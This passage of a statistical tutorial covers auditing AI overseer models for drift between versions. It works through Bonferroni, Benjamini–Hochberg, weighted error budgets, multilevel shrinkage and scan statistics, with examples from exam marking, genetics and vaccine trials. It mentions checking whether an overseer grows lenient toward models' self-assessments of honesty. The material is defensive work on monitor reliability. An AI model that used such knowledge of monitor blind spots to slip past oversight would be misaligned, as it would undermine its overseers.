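Suppose six of the twelve self-assessment cells in the worked audit have shifted by 8 points and no other cells have shifted. Over all 480 cells, a cell with a z of 2.67 has a 69 percent chance of being noise. But self-assessments make up only 1.3 percent of the unchanged cells and 32 percent of the cells with a z of about 2.67, so the correction lowers the probability for a self-assessment cell to about 3 percent. For any other case type it is 100 percent, because none of those cells has shifted. The combined 69 percent is wrong for both groups, and it makes a real shift look like probable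 noise because 468 of the 480 cells belong to other case types.

In this example the number of shifted cells is known, but Efron had to estimate the subgroup's share at each z, using a regression across all the voxels. One subgroup was a thin slice of 82 voxels near the back of the brain, far too few to analyse on their own, and the correction lowered their error rates substantially. In a simulation with 5,000 tests, 50 of them in the subgroup, the logarithm of the subgroup's estimated rate varied only 1.6 times as much as that of the overall rate, compared with the ten times we would expect from the subgroup's size alone.

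The method assumes that noise looks the same in the subgroup as elsewhere, and it needs many tests in total. Efron puts the minimum for reasonably accurate estimates at about 1,000. An audit of 480 cells falls short of that, so the correction is more useful for understanding the problem than for solving it.

### Giving self-assessments their own family

A simpler approach is to run Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure separately on the twelve self-assessment cells and on the other 468. At a rate of 10 percent, this greatly changes the chance of detecting each shifted cell:

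| What has moved | All 480 cells together | Self-assessments separately |
|---|---|---|
| One self-assessment cell, by 8 points | 19% | 61% |
| All twelve, by 8 points each | 35% | about 90% |

With Bonferroni's correction, an auditor who splits the tests into two families and allows each a 5 percent chance of any false alarm raises the overall limit to 10 percent. Efron argues that splitting is less of a problem with false discovery rates, because if a tenth of the alarms in each family are false, a tenth of the combined alarms are false too. But there is no exact proof that controlling the rate in each family controls the combined rate in finite samples, and Efron notes that it fails to do so when the expected number of alarms is very small.

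An auditor checking for drift usually expects few alarms. If one self-assessment cell had shifted and the auditor treated each of the 40 case types as its own family at 10 percent, the auditor could expect about four false alarms from the 39 unchanged types and about 0.6 correct alarms from the shifted one. Splitting off one family is much safer, but if nothing has drifted, two families at 10 percent still have a 19 percent chance of producing a false alarm. Running each at 5 percent lowers that to about 10 percent.

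### Reserving part of the error budget

The auditor does not have to choose between equal treatment and complete separation. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, developed a method that gives some tests an easier threshold and pays for it with a stricter one elsewhere:

1. Before seeing any p-values, give each test a weight, with an average weight of 1.
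2. Divide each p-value by its weight.
3. Apply Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, Bonferroni's or Holm's to the results.

They proved that the weighted versions still control the intended error rates. Bonferroni's correction does so because a cell with weight w raises a false alarm with probability w × 0.05/480, and the weights add up to 480, so these probabilities add up to at most 5 percent. In *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, Roeder and Wasserman (2009) describe the condition on the weights as a budget.

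Suppose the auditor reserves half of the 5 percent for one suspected cell, for example one overseer's verdicts on the honesty of self-assessments. That cell then has a weight of 240 and each of the others has a weight of about 0.5. The suspected cell needs a z of only 1.96, and the threshold elsewhere rises from 3.71 to 3.88. If ξ is the expected z in a shifted cell, its power is

power = probability that a standard normal value exceeds (threshold − ξ)

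With ξ = 2.67, reserving different shares of the budget gives these results:

| Share reserved | Threshold, suspected cell | Power if it has shifted | Threshold elsewhere | Power if another cell has shifted instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.71 | 15% | 3.71 | 15% |
| A tenth | 2.58 | 54% | 3.73 | 14% |
| Half | 1.96 | 76% | 3.88 | 11% |
| Nine tenths | 1.70 | 83% | 4.26 | 6% |

If the false-alarm budget were split equally, the auditor would need about 550 cases of each type instead of 200 to reach 76 percent power. The other cells lose little power because the normal curve falls steeply in its tail. Halving their share of the budget reduces the allowed false-alarm rate from one in 9,600 tests to about one in 19,000, which raises the threshold by only 0.17 on the z scale.

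### If the suspicion is wrong

When the shift is in another cell, reserving half the budget lowers the power to find it from 15 to 11 percent. If exactly one cell has shifted, reserving half still improves the overall chance of finding it when the auditor gives the suspected cell more than about a 6 percent chance of being the shifted one. For reserving a tenth of the budget, the threshold is only about 1.5 percent. Without any prior knowledge, the suspected cell's chance would be 1 in 480, or 0.2 percent.

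This lopsidedness is general. Roeder and Wasserman show that a few large weights gain a lot of power when they are right and lose very little when they are wrong, if the remaining weights stay close to 1. Genovese and colleagues likewise found that poor guesses reduce power only slightly "as long as the weights are not too large". Reserving nine tenths of the budget breaks that condition. Compared with reserving half, it adds 7 points of power in the suspected cell but roughly halves the power everywhere else.

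A narrow guess can also be slightly wrong. If the auditor reserves half the budget for honesty but the overseer has changed on accuracy, the affected cell has to pass the threshold of 3.88. Spreading the reserve over all twelve self-assessment cells gives each a threshold of 2.87 and a power of 42 percent. That is much less than 76 percent, but the auditor doesn't have to guess the right overseer and criterion.

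The best weights can be largest for moderate expected shifts. In Roeder and Wasserman's formula for maximum average power, the ideal threshold for a test with expected z of ξ is ξ/2 + c/ξ, where c is a constant that keeps the weights within the budget. When c is positive, this threshold is lowest at a moderate ξ, because a very large shift would raise an alarm anyway and a very small one would probably go undetected even with a lower threshold.

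Reserving the budget also shifts false alarms toward the suspected cell. If nothing has drifted, that cell has a 2.5 percent chance of raising an alarm, compared with 0.01 percent under equal weights. A false alarm is therefore quite likely to match what the auditor already believed, so the auditor should reread the flipped cases before acting on an alarm.

### Why the choice has to come first

The calculations above hold only if the auditor chooses the weights before seeing which way the verdicts flipped. Among 480 unchanged cells, about twelve will have a z above 1.96. An auditor who looked at the results first and then gave half the budget to the most suspicious cell would raise a false alarm in almost every audit.

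Choosing a whole case type in this way is less obviously wrong but still misleading. Suppose the auditor adds up the flips for each of the 40 types, picks the type that has moved most toward leniency and tests it at the 2.5 percent level. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is 64 percent.

The brain data have the same weakness. The thin slice near the back had more high z values than expected from its background, with a p-value of 0.001. But Efron drew attention to the slice because a plot showed several large values in it, so that p-value is too small.

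The weights can still come from data that were not used to compute the p-values. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes that data-dependent weights are valid if they are independent of the p-values and satisfy a version of the budget condition. Suitable sources include published evidence that models are lenient about their own actions and an audit of the previous upgrade on other cases.

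The auditor can even use the number of flips in each cell of the current audit, ignoring their direction, because in an unchanged cell that number gives no information about which way the flips went. The auditor could give more weight to cells where the two versions disagree more often than two runs of the old version did. This would not help in the worked audit, because 18 percent of verdicts flip in every cell.

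### Testing groups first

If drift is likely to affect several related cells, the auditor can test each case type as a group and look at single cells only where the group raises an alarm. Geneticists test groups of genes in a similar way. Efron reanalysed a study that compared 17 normal cell lines with 33 that had mutations in the gene p53. With a false discovery rate of 10 percent, only one of the 10,100 genes was significant. Efron then tested 40 genes that p53 is known to activate and found that the group's share of all genes rose with z (z = 4.54, p about 0.000006). That p-value is small enough to remain significant after a correction for several hundred other gene sets. After the correction for subgroups, six of the 40 genes had a local false discovery rate below 10 percent.

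In the worked audit, there are 40 groups of twelve cells. The group test adds up the flips in all twelve cells and applies Bonferroni's correction for 40 tests, which gives a threshold of 3.02. If the cells are independent, it compares with testing all 480 cells separately as follows:

| Self-assessment cells that have shifted by 8 points | Group test raises an alarm | At least one shifted cell passes 3.71 |
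|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 15% |
| Four (one overseer on every criterion) | 52% | 47% |
| All twelve | over 99% | 86% |

Testing by groups is the wrong method for a shift in a single cell, because adding up the flips across the group dilutes the shift again. Group testing beats separate tests only once about a third of the cells in the group have shifted. Its advantage shrinks if the same cases flip on several criteria at once, because the extra criteria then add less evidence.

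An alarm for the group shows which case type has drifted but not which overseer or criterion. The auditor can test for that by having both versions judge 200 fresh self-assessments and correcting for twelve tests, which uses a further 5 percent error budget. Each shifted cell then has about a 51 percent chance of raising an alarm.

### The case against routine correction

All of these methods assume that the auditor should correct for multiple comparisons, but many epidemiologists disagree. The best-known objection comes from Kenneth Rothman, the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology*. He argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that correction reduces false alarms only by making researchers miss more real effects. Routine correction also assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the default explanation for everything, and Rothman thought this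 undermined the purpose of empirical research.

In the worked audit, correcting for multiple comparisons lowers power from 85 to 15 percent, so the audit misses many more real effects. The objection to the universal null hypothesis is weaker here than in epidemiology, because a provider may be serving the same model as last month. If so, every difference between the two snapshots is noise.

Mark Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, takes a narrower position in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (2024), which builds on a 2021 paper. He argues that the need for correction depends on the claim. Researchers must correct when any one of several significant results would be enough to support the claim, because each test gives them another chance to be wrong. A claim that rests on one test of one hypothesis keeps its 5 percent error rate, even if the researcher tests millions of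 other hypotheses alongside it.

In *multiple testing*, a short summary of the 2021 paper, Rubin illustrates this with a cartoon in which scientists test whether 20 colours of jelly bean cause acne. By this reasoning, they can say without correction that green jelly beans cause acne, but they need a correction to say that at least one colour does.

Rubin also cites a review by Miguel García-Pérez of 109 psychology articles that had corrected for multiple tests. All of them drew conclusions about individual hypotheses, and none drew conclusions about the family as a whole. In Rubin's view, those researchers had lost statistical power needlessly.

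### The defence of family-wise control

Goeman (2022), reviewing Rubin's 2021 paper, replies that this misunderstands the family-wise error rate, which applies to any mix of true and false hypotheses, not only when there are no real effects. Testing 20 jelly bean colours without correction gives a 64 percent chance of a false claim if none of them causes acne, and still a 60 percent chance if two do. A researcher who controls this rate can therefore make claims about individual colours.

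Frane makes the same point about Bonferroni's correction. Critics had compared it to telling a doctor that some of a patient's 20 laboratory tests are abnormal without saying which. Frane answers that this describes a single overall test, while Bonferroni's correction supports a statement about each result. Goeman and Frane are right about the mathematics, so a cell that passes 3.71 in the worked audit supports the claim that this particular cell has drifted.

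Goeman also finds a contradiction in Rubin's rule, which requires less evidence for more specific claims when it should require more. The rule could allow a researcher to conclude that teal jelly beans cause acne but not that at least one colour does.

### Two claims about an overseer

An auditor might want to report that the overseer drifted somewhere, or that it drifted on self-assessments. Here the second claim refers to one overseer and one criterion, chosen in advance. The table shows the z that each rule requires and the chance that the shifted cell in the worked audit reaches it.

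| Rule | "It drifted somewhere" | "It drifted on self-assessments" |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct (Rothman) | 1.645 in any cell; 85% | 1.645; 85% |
| Correct only the "somewhere" claim (Rubin) | 3.71 in any cell; 15% | 1.645; 85% |
| Family-wise control, equal budget | 3.71 in any cell; 15% | 3.71; 15% |
| Family-wise control, half reserved | 1.96 in the suspected cell or 3.88 elsewhere; 76% | 1.96; 76% |

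Testing without any correction is useless for the first claim. About 24 unchanged cells will pass the 1.645 threshold, so the auditor would report drift in practically every audit, whether or not there was any.

Rubin's rule works well for the second claim if the auditor really did set out to test self-assessments, but it requires more correction than it first appears to. If a shift on any of the four criteria would lead the auditor to say that the overseer drifted on self-assessments, the claim has four chances to be wrong, so the threshold rises to 2.24 and the power falls to 66 percent. If a shift in any of the three overseers would also count, the claim has twelve chances to be wrong and the power falls to 51 percent.

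The rule is much less safe if the auditor runs all 480 tests and then reports only the self-assessment test because it was significant. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, argues that whether such selective reporting inflates error rates depends on the approach to statistics. For an auditor, how often an alarm is correct matters more. If one cell in 480 has shifted, only about 3 percent of uncorrected alarms are correct. If the auditor instead names one cell in advance and gives it a one-in-three chance of having shifted, an alarm there is correct about 89 percent of the time. Each test has a 5 percent error rate in both cases, but the probability that the tested cell has shifted, 1 − p₀ in Efron's formula, rises from 1 in 480 to 1 in 3.

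Naming the cell in advance also resolves much of Goeman's contradiction. If the auditor would have acted only on an alarm in the suspected cell, a z of 2.67 there supports both claims, since drift on self-assessments is drift somewhere. It supports neither claim if the auditor would have acted on an alarm in any of the 480 cells. The family should therefore consist of all the tests whose alarms could lead to the same decision. When any alarm would roll back all three overseers, all 480 cells form one family. When a different team is responsible for each overseer and acts only on its own results, there can be three families of 160 cells, each with a threshold of 3.42 and a power of 23 percent, but the chance of a false alarm in at least one family can then reach 15 percent.

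Goeman accepts that an uncorrected analysis can be defensible when the researcher presents all results side by side with equal emphasis. An auditor could present a table of 480 shifts this way if it is used only to choose cases for rereading. For an alarm that leads to a rollback, reserving part of a family-wise error budget is the better choice. In the worked audit, this makes power on the suspected cell 9 points lower than with no correction, but keeps the chance of any false claim at 5 percent.

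In another review of Rubin's paper, Greenland (2022) sides with Rubin but criticises treating full correction and no correction as the only options. Greenland recommends hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and pull noisy estimates toward the average of their group. An auditor would then get an estimated shift for every cell instead of a list of alarms, but would still have to decide which cells to group together.

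## Exam markers who grow stricter or more lenient

Greenland recommends using hierarchical models instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. Researchers in educational testing, who usually call these multilevel models, already use them to check whether exam markers grow stricter or more lenient as they work through large numbers of scripts. Their results suggest that human drift often affects only some markers or some criteria. Whether a multilevel model can detect such drift depends on its assumptions about the cells.

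### Which markers drift, and on what

*Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) examined the marking of a national English writing test that 14-year-olds in England took in 2008. The markers as a group showed no significant drift, but the severity of individual markers varied significantly over time. Markers' experience made no significant difference to their severity.

Both findings can be true if some markers became stricter while others became more lenient. An exam board that checked only the average would conclude that its markers were stable, even though a change in an individual marker could still affect a student's marks.

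Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, looked for other kinds of change in the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American high-school students take for college credit. They used a Rasch model, which separates the student's ability from the marker's severity. In its simplest form,

log odds of a mark rather than the mark below it = ability − severity − difficulty of that step on the scale

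To look for drift, the researcher checks whether a marker's scores depart from this pattern more, or in a different way, as marking goes on. Some markers' accuracy changed significantly during the scoring, while others changed how they used the scale. A marker who starts to avoid the highest and lowest marks may give the same average mark as before, so a test for severity would miss the change. (With many markers to check, some of these changes may be false alarms.)

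Drift can also depend on the criterion. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) followed a testing programme over several administrations. Scoring in mathematics was relatively stable. Markers became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. According to a summary from Measurement Inc., a company that scores tests, the cumulative effect on a student's scaled score was less than one point. That is reassuring for students, whose final score combines many judgments, but less so for someone who relies on the score for one trait.

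Eckes found a similar unevenness in markers of TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language. Their severity was fairly consistent across examinees but much less so across criteria. The finding concerns severity at one time rather than drift, but it is a reason to give each criterion its own cell.

Some kinds of drift are hard to detect even with a suitable model. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, by Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, reports simulations in which a Rasch model was useful for finding markers whose use of the scale had changed, at least when the change was moderate or large. For practice and fatigue effects, power exceeded 50 percent only when the effects were very large. False alarms stayed close to the expected rate, but because the check often misses fatigue, a clean result is weak evidence that markers are not tiring.

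### A rescoring sample that creates drift

Testing programmes often look for drift by having current markers rescore responses from an earlier occasion, the same design as a snapshot comparison. They may sample equal numbers of responses from each score category so that rare scores are well represented, but this sampling can make an unchanged marker appear to drift.

Suppose a marker passes 80 percent of responses on the first reading, and on the second reading 9 percent of all responses flip from pass to fail and 9 percent from fail to pass. The noise is balanced over the whole pool, but 45 percent of the responses that first failed have flipped, compared with 11 percent of those that first passed. In a sample of 100 responses that first passed and 100 that first failed, about 45 would flip toward leniency and 11 toward strictness. McNemar's test would show a large shift toward leniency,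 with a z of about 4.5.

The auditor can undo the imbalance by weighting each group by its share of the original pool. Here 0.2 × 45 and 0.8 × 11.25 both equal 9, and the apparent drift disappears.

### Shrinking an estimate toward its group

A multilevel model estimates many shifts together. It assumes that the true shifts vary around a common average μ with variance τ², and that each observed shift y differs from the true one by noise with standard error s. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of a true shift is

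estimate = μ + B × (y − μ), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The factor B lies between 0 and 1. When the cells differ a lot and the noise is small, B is near 1 and the estimate stays close to the observed shift. When the noise is larger than the differences between cells, B is near 0 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage, or partial pooling, because it lies between estimating each cell separately and giving them all the same estimate.

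Suppose markers' true changes in severity average zero and have a standard deviation of one mark. If the difference between two readings of one essay has a standard deviation of three marks, checking nine essays gives an estimate of a marker's change with a standard error of one mark. B is then 0.5, so an observed change of two marks shrinks to an estimate of one. With 36 essays, the standard error falls to half a mark and B rises to 0.8, so an observed change of two marks shrinks only to 1.6.

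### The argument that shrinkage replaces correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a multilevel model usually makes corrections unnecessary. Bonferroni's correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens the uncertainty around them. A multilevel model moves the estimates closer together, especially when noise could explain the differences between them. This shrinks extreme results that are probably noise, so they are less likely to be mistaken for discoveries.

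They also doubt that false alarms in the usual sense matter much. They argue that hardly any effect in social science is exactly zero, so the serious errors are getting an effect's direction wrong or badly misjudging its size.

Gelman and colleagues' best-known example comes from eight American high schools that coached students for the SAT, a college entrance exam. The school with the largest estimated benefit gained 28 points, with a standard error of 15. A multilevel model lowered that estimate to 11 points, because the schools differed little more than they would from noise alone. Gelman and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such studies, in which the true benefits had a standard deviation of 5 points, and compared every pair of schools. Without correction, at least one of the 28 comparisons was significant in 47 percent of the studies, and 63 percent of the significant comparisons had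 the right direction. With the multilevel model, at least one comparison was significant in 5 percent of the studies, and 89 percent of the significant comparisons had the right direction.

The argument works well in a drift audit if every cell has moved a little. Suppose the true shifts in the 480 cells of the worked audit follow a normal curve around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same as the standard error. Then about half the cells have become more lenient. B is 0.5. The table shows how many alarms for leniency each method would raise if the cells were independent.

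| Method | Alarms | Alarms in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59 | 94% |
| Multilevel model, flagging cells with at least a 95% probability of leniency | 24 | 98% |
| Bonferroni's correction | 2 | over 99% |

The multilevel model finds about twelve times as many shifts as Bonferroni's correction, and fewer than one of its 24 alarms has the wrong direction. An auditor who believed that new versions of an overseer usually change slightly on every case type would have little reason to use another method.

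### What happens to a lone shift

The formula assumes exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the auditor has no reason to expect one cell to have moved more than another. All the shifts then look like draws from one distribution. If that distribution is normal, the model also rules out the case where 479 cells have stayed the same and one has moved a long way.

That is the world of the worked audit. With one shift of 8 points and 479 of zero, the variance between cells is about 64/480, or 0.13 squared points, while the noise variance is 3² = 9. So

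B = 0.13 / (0.13 + 9) = 0.015

and an observed shift of 8 points shrinks to about 0.1. The model puts the probability that this cell has become more lenient at all at about 64 percent. To reach 95 percent with the same variance between cells, the observed shift would have to be about 40 points, which is impossible in a cell where only 18 percent of verdicts flip.

In practice the auditor also has to estimate the variance between cells, which is too small to measure with 480 cells. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.6, more than four times the true variance. In roughly four audits out of ten, the observed shifts would vary less than expected from noise alone, so a simple estimate of the variance would be zero and every cell would receive the same estimated shift.

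Bonferroni's correction also treats all cells alike, as Gelman and colleagues point out in defence of multilevel models. But it leaves the estimate of 8 points unchanged and still has a 15 percent chance of raising an alarm. The simple multilevel model has almost no chance of raising one, and an auditor who read only its estimates would see nothing worth investigating.

Gelman and colleagues warn against the simple model when the comparisons have more structure. For example, in a study with five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, they would not model the 120 combinations as exchangeable. When they analysed eight sites and eight cognitive tests together, they let the average effect depend on the child's age at the test and on whether the test was verbal. An auditor could similarly let the average shift differ between self-assessments and other case types.

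### Grouping by case type

Suppose all twelve self-assessment cells have moved by 8 points. If the model treats the 480 cells as one group, the variance between them is 1.56, B is 0.15, and each self-assessment cell's estimated shift is only about 1.2 points.

If the model groups the cells by case type, it estimates one average shift for each of the 40 types. The variance between types is still 1.56, but averaging twelve cells per type reduces the noise variance from 9 to 0.75 if the cells are independent. B rises to 1.56/(1.56 + 0.75), or 0.675, so the estimate retains 5.4 of the 8 points.

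The cells are unlikely to be independent, because the same cases appear on all four criteria. If each overseer's four criteria always flipped together, the twelve cells would contain only three separate measurements. The noise variance would then be 3, and about 2.7 points would remain.

If only one self-assessment cell has moved, the average for its case type has moved by only 0.67 points, so grouping hardly helps. The model then discounts the shift further because the other eleven cells of that type have not moved.

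### Heavier tails

One remedy is to replace the normal curve for the true shifts with a heavier-tailed distribution. This distribution is part of the prior, the auditor's assumptions about the shifts before seeing the data. A normal curve makes a shift many times larger than usual practically impossible, so the model treats almost all of an apparent shift that large as noise. With heavier tails, the model can allow for an occasional very large shift while still assuming that most are tiny.

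The Cauchy distribution is a common example. If half of the true shifts lie within 0.1 points of zero and the rest follow its tails, an observed shift of 15 points shrinks only to 13.6, compared with 0.2 under the normal prior from the worked audit. But the Cauchy prior reduces an observed shift of 8 points to about 1.1, because a z of 2.67 is not unusual enough among 480 cells to be confidently distinguished from noise.

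Gelman and colleagues describe a case where a heavy-tailed prior rightly removed most of an effect. A study of about 2,000 people reported that 52 percent of the babies of "very attractive" parents were girls, compared with 44 percent for everyone else. Gelman and colleagues counted about 20 possible comparisons in the study. Real differences in sex ratio rarely exceed one percentage point. Under the heavy-tailed prior, which allowed for larger effects but treated them as unlikely, the probability that attractive parents have more daughters was only 58 percent.

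### Letting most cells be exactly zero

Another remedy is to have the model estimate the probability that each cell has shifted at all. Its prior combines a probability that the shift is exactly zero with a distribution of sizes for nonzero shifts.

An effect of exactly zero is more plausible in a drift audit than in most social science, because the overseer may not have changed at all. Gelman and colleagues themselves accept that such effects can make sense in genetics.

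Scott Berry and Donald Berry developed a model of this kind in 2004 to detect side effects in drug trials. A trial may record dozens of side effects, and doctors already group them by body system, such as the skin or the respiratory tract. For side effect j in body system b, the model is

log odds in the control group = γ

log odds in the treated group = γ + θ

θ = 0 with probability π, otherwise a draw from a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ²

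Each side effect has its own γ and θ, and each body system has its own π, μ and σ². The model also estimates how π, μ and σ² vary between systems. If several side effects in one system become more common, π falls for that system, and the model assigns a higher probability to a real increase in another of its side effects. Xia, Ma and Carlin later extended the method, in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, to rates that account for how long each patient was in the trial.

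### Forty side effects of a vaccine

In *Applied Bayesian Approaches in Safety and Pharmacovigilance*, Grieve reports results from a trial of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children in the control group received the chickenpox vaccine separately, six weeks later. The analysis covers 40 types of side effect in eight body systems, with 148 children in the treated group and 132 in the control group.

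Four side effects had uncorrected p-values below 0.05. The smallest was 0.0025, for irritability, which is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so none of the four would be significant after that correction. The table shows the probability that the combined vaccine increased each side effect, first in a multilevel model without exact zeros and then in Berry and Berry's model.

| Side effect | Treated, of 148 | Control, of 132 | p-value | Without exact zeros | With exact zeros |
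|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritability | 75 | 43 | 0.0025 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Rash | 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 99.7% | 58% |
| Diarrhoea | 24 | 10 | 0.029 | 98.7% | 52% |
| Measles-like rash | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 97.6% | 33% |
| Fatigue | 57 | 40 | 0.17 | 95.6% | 44% |
| Upper respiratory infection | 28 | 20 | 0.43 | 94.3% | 3% |

At a cut-off of 95 percent, the first model flags five side effects, one more than the uncorrected tests. The second model flags only irritability, which the Bonferroni correction would have missed.

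Fatigue and upper respiratory infection have almost the same probability in the first model but very different ones in the second. Fatigue belongs to a group of five side effects, all of which had more cases among the treated children. Upper respiratory infection belongs to a group of eleven in which little else differed, so the second model treats the infection's eight extra cases as chance.

The grouping matters even more when there is little data. Five side effects, including constipation and crying, each occurred in two treated children and no control children. The probability of an increase was 3 percent for constipation and 34 percent for crying, which is in a group of three that includes irritability. Because the counts are the same, the difference comes from the size of the group and the other side effects in it.

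A drift auditor would see the same effect in both directions. If one overseer's judgments of the honesty of self-assessments shifted a lot, small shifts in neighbouring cells would look more credible, although they might be noise. Eleven unchanged neighbours would also make a real shift in one cell look less credible, as the rest of the respiratory group did for upper respiratory infection.

### How well the two models separate real effects from noise

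*A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals* (Carragher, 2015) simulated trials with 45 types of side effect in eight body systems. The treatment made nine of them more common: all seven in one system and two of the four in another. The results below are averages over 500 simulated trials with 450 patients in each group.

| Method | Real effects found | False alarms per trial |
|---|---|---|
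| No correction | 97% | 1.4 |
| Bonferroni | 72% | 0.02 |
| Benjamini and Hochberg | 89% | 0.2 |
| Multilevel model without exact zeros | nearly 100% | 1.2 |
| Berry and Berry's model | 96% | 0.02 |

The multilevel model without exact zeros raised almost as many false alarms as uncorrected tests. With 1,100 patients in each group, the model raised 705 over the 500 trials and the uncorrected tests raised 707. More data reduces the noise relative to the differences between side effects, so B approaches 1 and the model stops shrinking its estimates. That is harmless if no effect is exactly zero, but here 36 of the 45 were.

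Gelman and colleagues' argument can therefore fail when many cells have not moved at all. The model shrinks a single shift away along with the noise, but if there are many large shifts, it hardly shrinks the noise.

Berry and Berry's model avoided both problems in this simulation, but the simulation suited it because the real effects were concentrated in two body systems, as the model assumes, and none was alone in its group. Carragher also chose the 95 percent cut-off somewhat arbitrarily, and the methods differed less in similar simulations where the side effects were independent.

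### How likely was a shift in the first place?

For a lone shifted cell, the result depends heavily on the prior probability of a shift. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of a shift after the audit = odds before the audit × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observed result is if the cell has shifted than if it has not. If the auditor knows that any shift would be exactly 8 points, an observed z of 2.67 has a likelihood ratio of about 35.

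An auditor rarely knows the size of a shift in advance. If the shift could be toward strictness or leniency and its size follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the ratio falls to about 8, because the prior also covers many sizes that fit the data badly. The table shows the probability that the cell has shifted in each case.

| Probability before the audit | Afterwards, if the size is known | Afterwards, if the size is unknown |
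|---|---|---|
| 1 in 480 | 7% | 2% |
| 1% | 26% | 7% |
| 5% | 65% | 29% |
| 10% | 80% | 47% |
| 1 in 3 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 89% |

The verdicts are the same in every row. An auditor who flags cells above 90 percent would flag this one only if a shift was already quite likely and its size was known. With a prior of 1 in 480, the cell would need a z of about 3.65 to be more likely shifted than not. That is close to the Bonferroni threshold of 3.71.

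A model can estimate the share of shifted cells from the audit itself if many have shifted, but not reliably from one. The conclusion about this cell depends heavily on whether 0.2 or 1 percent of cells usually shift, and an audit with one moderately high z gives almost no information about which is right. The auditor has to get that number from elsewhere, such as earlier upgrades of the same overseer.

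The prior therefore serves the same purpose as the error budget in a weighted correction, and the auditor likewise has to choose it before looking at the results. Setting a prior is harder, because the auditor has to specify the probability of a shift and a plausible size for it, but the auditor also gets a probability that the shift is real.

### Multilevel models for AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a framework for such models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe how it works. An AI evaluation has several levels: repeated attempts at a question, questions within a subject and subjects within a broader domain. In one of their examples, the success rates of two models across four benchmarks follow

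log odds of success = average for the subdomain

subdomain average = domain average + random difference

domain average = model average + random difference

The framework assumes that the differences at each level follow a normal curve, and it estimates the curve's spread from the data. Luettgau and colleagues used it to compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found the same differences as conventional t-tests, with GPT-4o scoring higher on one coding benchmark and one reading benchmark. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so shrinkage changed the estimates only slightly, as the formula predicts.

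They present the framework as especially useful when data are scarce, and say it needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in a single model. For a drift audit, that is true only if the cells resemble draws from the assumed distribution. The normal distributions in their examples would shrink a lone shift among 480 cells almost to nothing, so an auditor would need a different prior, such as one that allows exact zeros.

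The third example from Luettgau and colleagues is closer to what an audit needs. It covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each task in each setting. Most tasks had success rates of either zero or 100 percent, so they gave each task its own effect. An audit could do the same for each frozen case, which would preserve the pairing between the old and new verdicts. It could then add an effect of the new version for each cell.

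The auditor should not adopt their rule for deciding whether two results differ. They treat two success rates as different if their 95 percent intervals do not overlap, as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other, and as inconclusive otherwise. Suppose the old version of an overseer passes 50 percent of 200 cases and the new one passes 58 percent. Ignoring shrinkage, the intervals run from about 43 to 57 percent and from 51 to 65 percent. Because they overlap, the result is inconclusive under this rule, although the paired test gives a z of 2.67. The intervals would separate only if the shift were about 14 points.

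The rule for equivalence is even riskier. A cell with very few cases has a wide interval, which may contain a narrow one only because there is too little data to tell the two apart. The auditor can avoid both problems by calculating the probability distribution of the shift itself, which a Bayesian model provides directly, and by deciding in advance what size of shift is too small to matter.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a related framework for assessing an AI judge's reliability while also answering the main research question. By contrast, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package built mainly on conventional, non-Bayesian statistics, although its comparison of methods for calculating intervals provides some evidence in favour of Bayesian ones. It treats the choice between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods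 as less important than reporting uncertainty at all, which many AI evaluations still don't do.

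## A search for the subgroup a risk score gets wrong

Group tests and multilevel models require the auditor to decide in advance which cells belong together. If the drift follows a different pattern, such as one overseer's verdicts on two criteria across six unrelated case types, the chosen groups will dilute it. With a scan statistic, the auditor instead scores every candidate group and compares the highest score with the highest that chance alone would produce.

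Scans of this kind are common in disease surveillance. Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, gives the example of a 20 percent rise in fever cases at three local hospitals. The rise may be too small to stand out at any one hospital and too local to show up in the citywide total.

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) used the same idea to check risk scores. Its main example was COMPAS, which some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Zhang and Neill searched for the subgroup of defendants whose reoffending differed most from the predictions.

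### Scoring a subgroup

Let p be the predicted probability that a defendant reoffends, and let y be 1 if the defendant did and 0 otherwise. The predicted odds are p/(1 − p). If the predictions are right, these are the true odds for everyone. The alternative is that in some subgroup S the true odds are q times the predicted ones. The score measures how much better the alternative fits the data:

score(S) = maximum over q of [log q × Σy − Σ log(1 − p + qp)]

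The sums run over the people in S. The score rises with the size of the error and the number of people affected. For modest errors it is roughly z²/2, so a score of 8 corresponds to a z of about 4.

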